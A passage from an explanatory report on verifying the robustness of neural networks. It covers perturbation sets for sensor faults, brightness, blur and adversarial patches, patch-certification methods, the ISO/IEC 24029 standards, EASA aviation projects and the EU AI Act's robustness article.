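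Confiance.ai tried the process on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual inspection in industry. Awadid and Robert report that companies' feedback led to improvements in AIMOS. They say the detailed results are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many models passed or how often formal evaluation would have been possible.

### Matching the perturbation set to real conditions

A proof for one perturbation set also holds for another only if the first set contains the second. In the runway study, a proof for noise of 0.1 also covers brightness changes of up to 0.1 and contrast changes of up to 0.1, which move no pixel by more than 0.075. A proof for brightness does not cover noise. If two sets only partly overlap, the proof covers only the shared part.

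The usual square around an input can reveal little about a broken sensor. The example network is proved robust around (0, 0) for ε = 0.4, but it fails if the first sensor sticks at 0.6 while the second still reads 0, because the margin is then 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2. The network is not robust at ε = 0.6, but that result doesn't show whether a fault in the second sensor alone would make it fail. If only x2 changes, the margin is 1 − |x2|, which stays at 0.1 or more for every reading between −0.9 and 0.9.

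For images, a dead pixel needs its own perturbation set, in which one pixel can take any value and the others stay fixed. Increasing ε, the limit on how much each pixel can change, does not solve the problem. A dead pixel can change a value from 1 to 0, so ε would have to be 1. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the set would then contain every possible image, and no useful classifier gives the same answer on all of them.

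The brightness layer in the runway study, as described, adds b without an upper limit, so a pixel of 0.9 becomes 1.2 when b is 0.3. A real camera would record 1. Marabou did not check that saturated image, so a proof for the unlimited version does not cover it. An engineer could correct this with two ReLU units per pixel, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) limits any value z to the range from 0 to 1.

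The extra layer could also handle a gradual fade from a sharp image to a blurred copy:

x(t) = sharp + t · (blurred − sharp), with t between 0 and 1.

The fade has a single input, t, like contrast. But a lens going out of focus produces a different sequence of images, which matches the fade only at the two ends. PRDNN's repair for foggy digits has the same limit because it assumes that fog thickens along a straight line like this. For changes that do not follow a straight line, such as those caused by a moving camera, a verifier needs either a larger set that encloses the changed images or a network that generates them. The competition benchmarks with the indoor robots and the slanted digits show that both approaches are possible for small changes and small networks.

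Physical attacks are further from the usual set of small pixel changes. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker who wanted to change every pixel would have to alter everything in the camera's view or break into the system. Using a sticker is much easier, but it makes a large change in one place, which is excluded when ε limits each pixel to a small change.

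Their method divides the image into fixed groups of pixels. The attacker may change at most k groups, each by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. Checking every choice of groups separately works for k = 1, but an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 196 groups of four, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten of them. Nakagawa and colleagues therefore replace the choice with one condition on the whole image:

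sum over all groups of the Euclidean change in that group ≤ kε.

Every permitted attack satisfies this condition, but some other changes do too, which makes the method sound but incomplete. On an adversarially trained digit network with two hidden layers of 20 units, it certified 91 of 100 images against one chosen wrong class. A mixed-integer verifier certified 70, but it allowed changes across the whole image, so the two results are only partly comparable.

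The certified patches are also far weaker than real stickers. In that test, the attacker could change one group of four pixels by a total distance of 0.1, while turning those pixels from black to white changes them by a distance of 2. A sticker of the same size that crosses the borders between groups can touch four groups, but k = 1 covers changes to only one. Nakagawa and colleagues tested only small, fully connected networks and left larger images for future work.

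A company has to decide which input changes its system will meet before it chooses a verifier. For the taxiing aircraft, Elboher and colleagues argue that lighting deserves particular attention because engineers can reduce some sensor noise but cannot control the weather or the time of day. The best verification results in their study were for brightness and contrast. In this case the realistic changes were also easier to verify, but it would be a mistake to choose changes only because a verifier can handle them.

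### Standards, aviation guidance and the AI Act

The international standards series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is an overview, which Europe's standards bodies adopted in December 2023. The overview sorts assessment methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones. "Empirical" here means field trials and expert judgement, whereas Confiance.ai uses the word for tests on perturbed data.

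The overview sets out a workflow of six steps: state the robustness goals, plan the tests, carry them out, analyse the outcome, interpret it and decide whether the system has met the goals. The test plan determines which methods to use, usually a combination. The overview has no explicit fallback rule, though it remarks that empirical methods complement the others where those are not sufficient or viable. If the system fails, the assessor returns to an earlier step. The examples given include new goals, other metrics and new tests, but not repairing the network. A company that only changed its metrics after a failure could pass without making the network any more robust.

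ISO/IEC's Part 2, a full international standard since August 2023, covers formal methods. It requires clearly defined attributes for the domain, the set of inputs for which the network is intended. Under the standard, a formal method should end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The standard also warns that a local guarantee does not extend to other samples. Its introduction describes formal methods as complementary to other methods, without ranking them first.

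ISO/IEC's Part 3 (2025), on statistical methods, was still a draft in December 2025, and the Greek consultation on the ISO/IEC draft (2026) ran from 2 February to 27 March. It is the most specific of the three parts about perturbations. A company would have to specify the perturbations and justify its choice, set the pass threshold before the assessment, and test meaningful combinations as well as single perturbations, as the runway study did with noise and brightness. The draft also calls for checking the effects of changed arithmetic and reordered calculations at deployment. These changes can invalidate a proof, as the backdoored digit networks showed.

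The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) investigated formal methods in its ForMuLA project with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. The project, completed in 2023, applied them to a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft components. According to EASA, it addressed the stability objectives in the agency's machine-learning guidance, which cover both the training algorithm and the trained model. Ducoffe and colleagues cite this guidance as a reason for their study because it lists local stability among the properties to assess and supports formal methods as a way to show compliance. A proof can therefore count as evidence of compliance, but this does not mean that verification must come before adversarial attacks.

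A later EASA project, MLEAP, studied robustness along with data quality and generalisation. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's announcement of the project's final report, early findings went into the second issue of the guidance, and the report will support the agency's rulemaking on AI.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against adversarial examples. The article does not require formal proof, set a value for ε or prescribe an order of stages. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*,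 2026).
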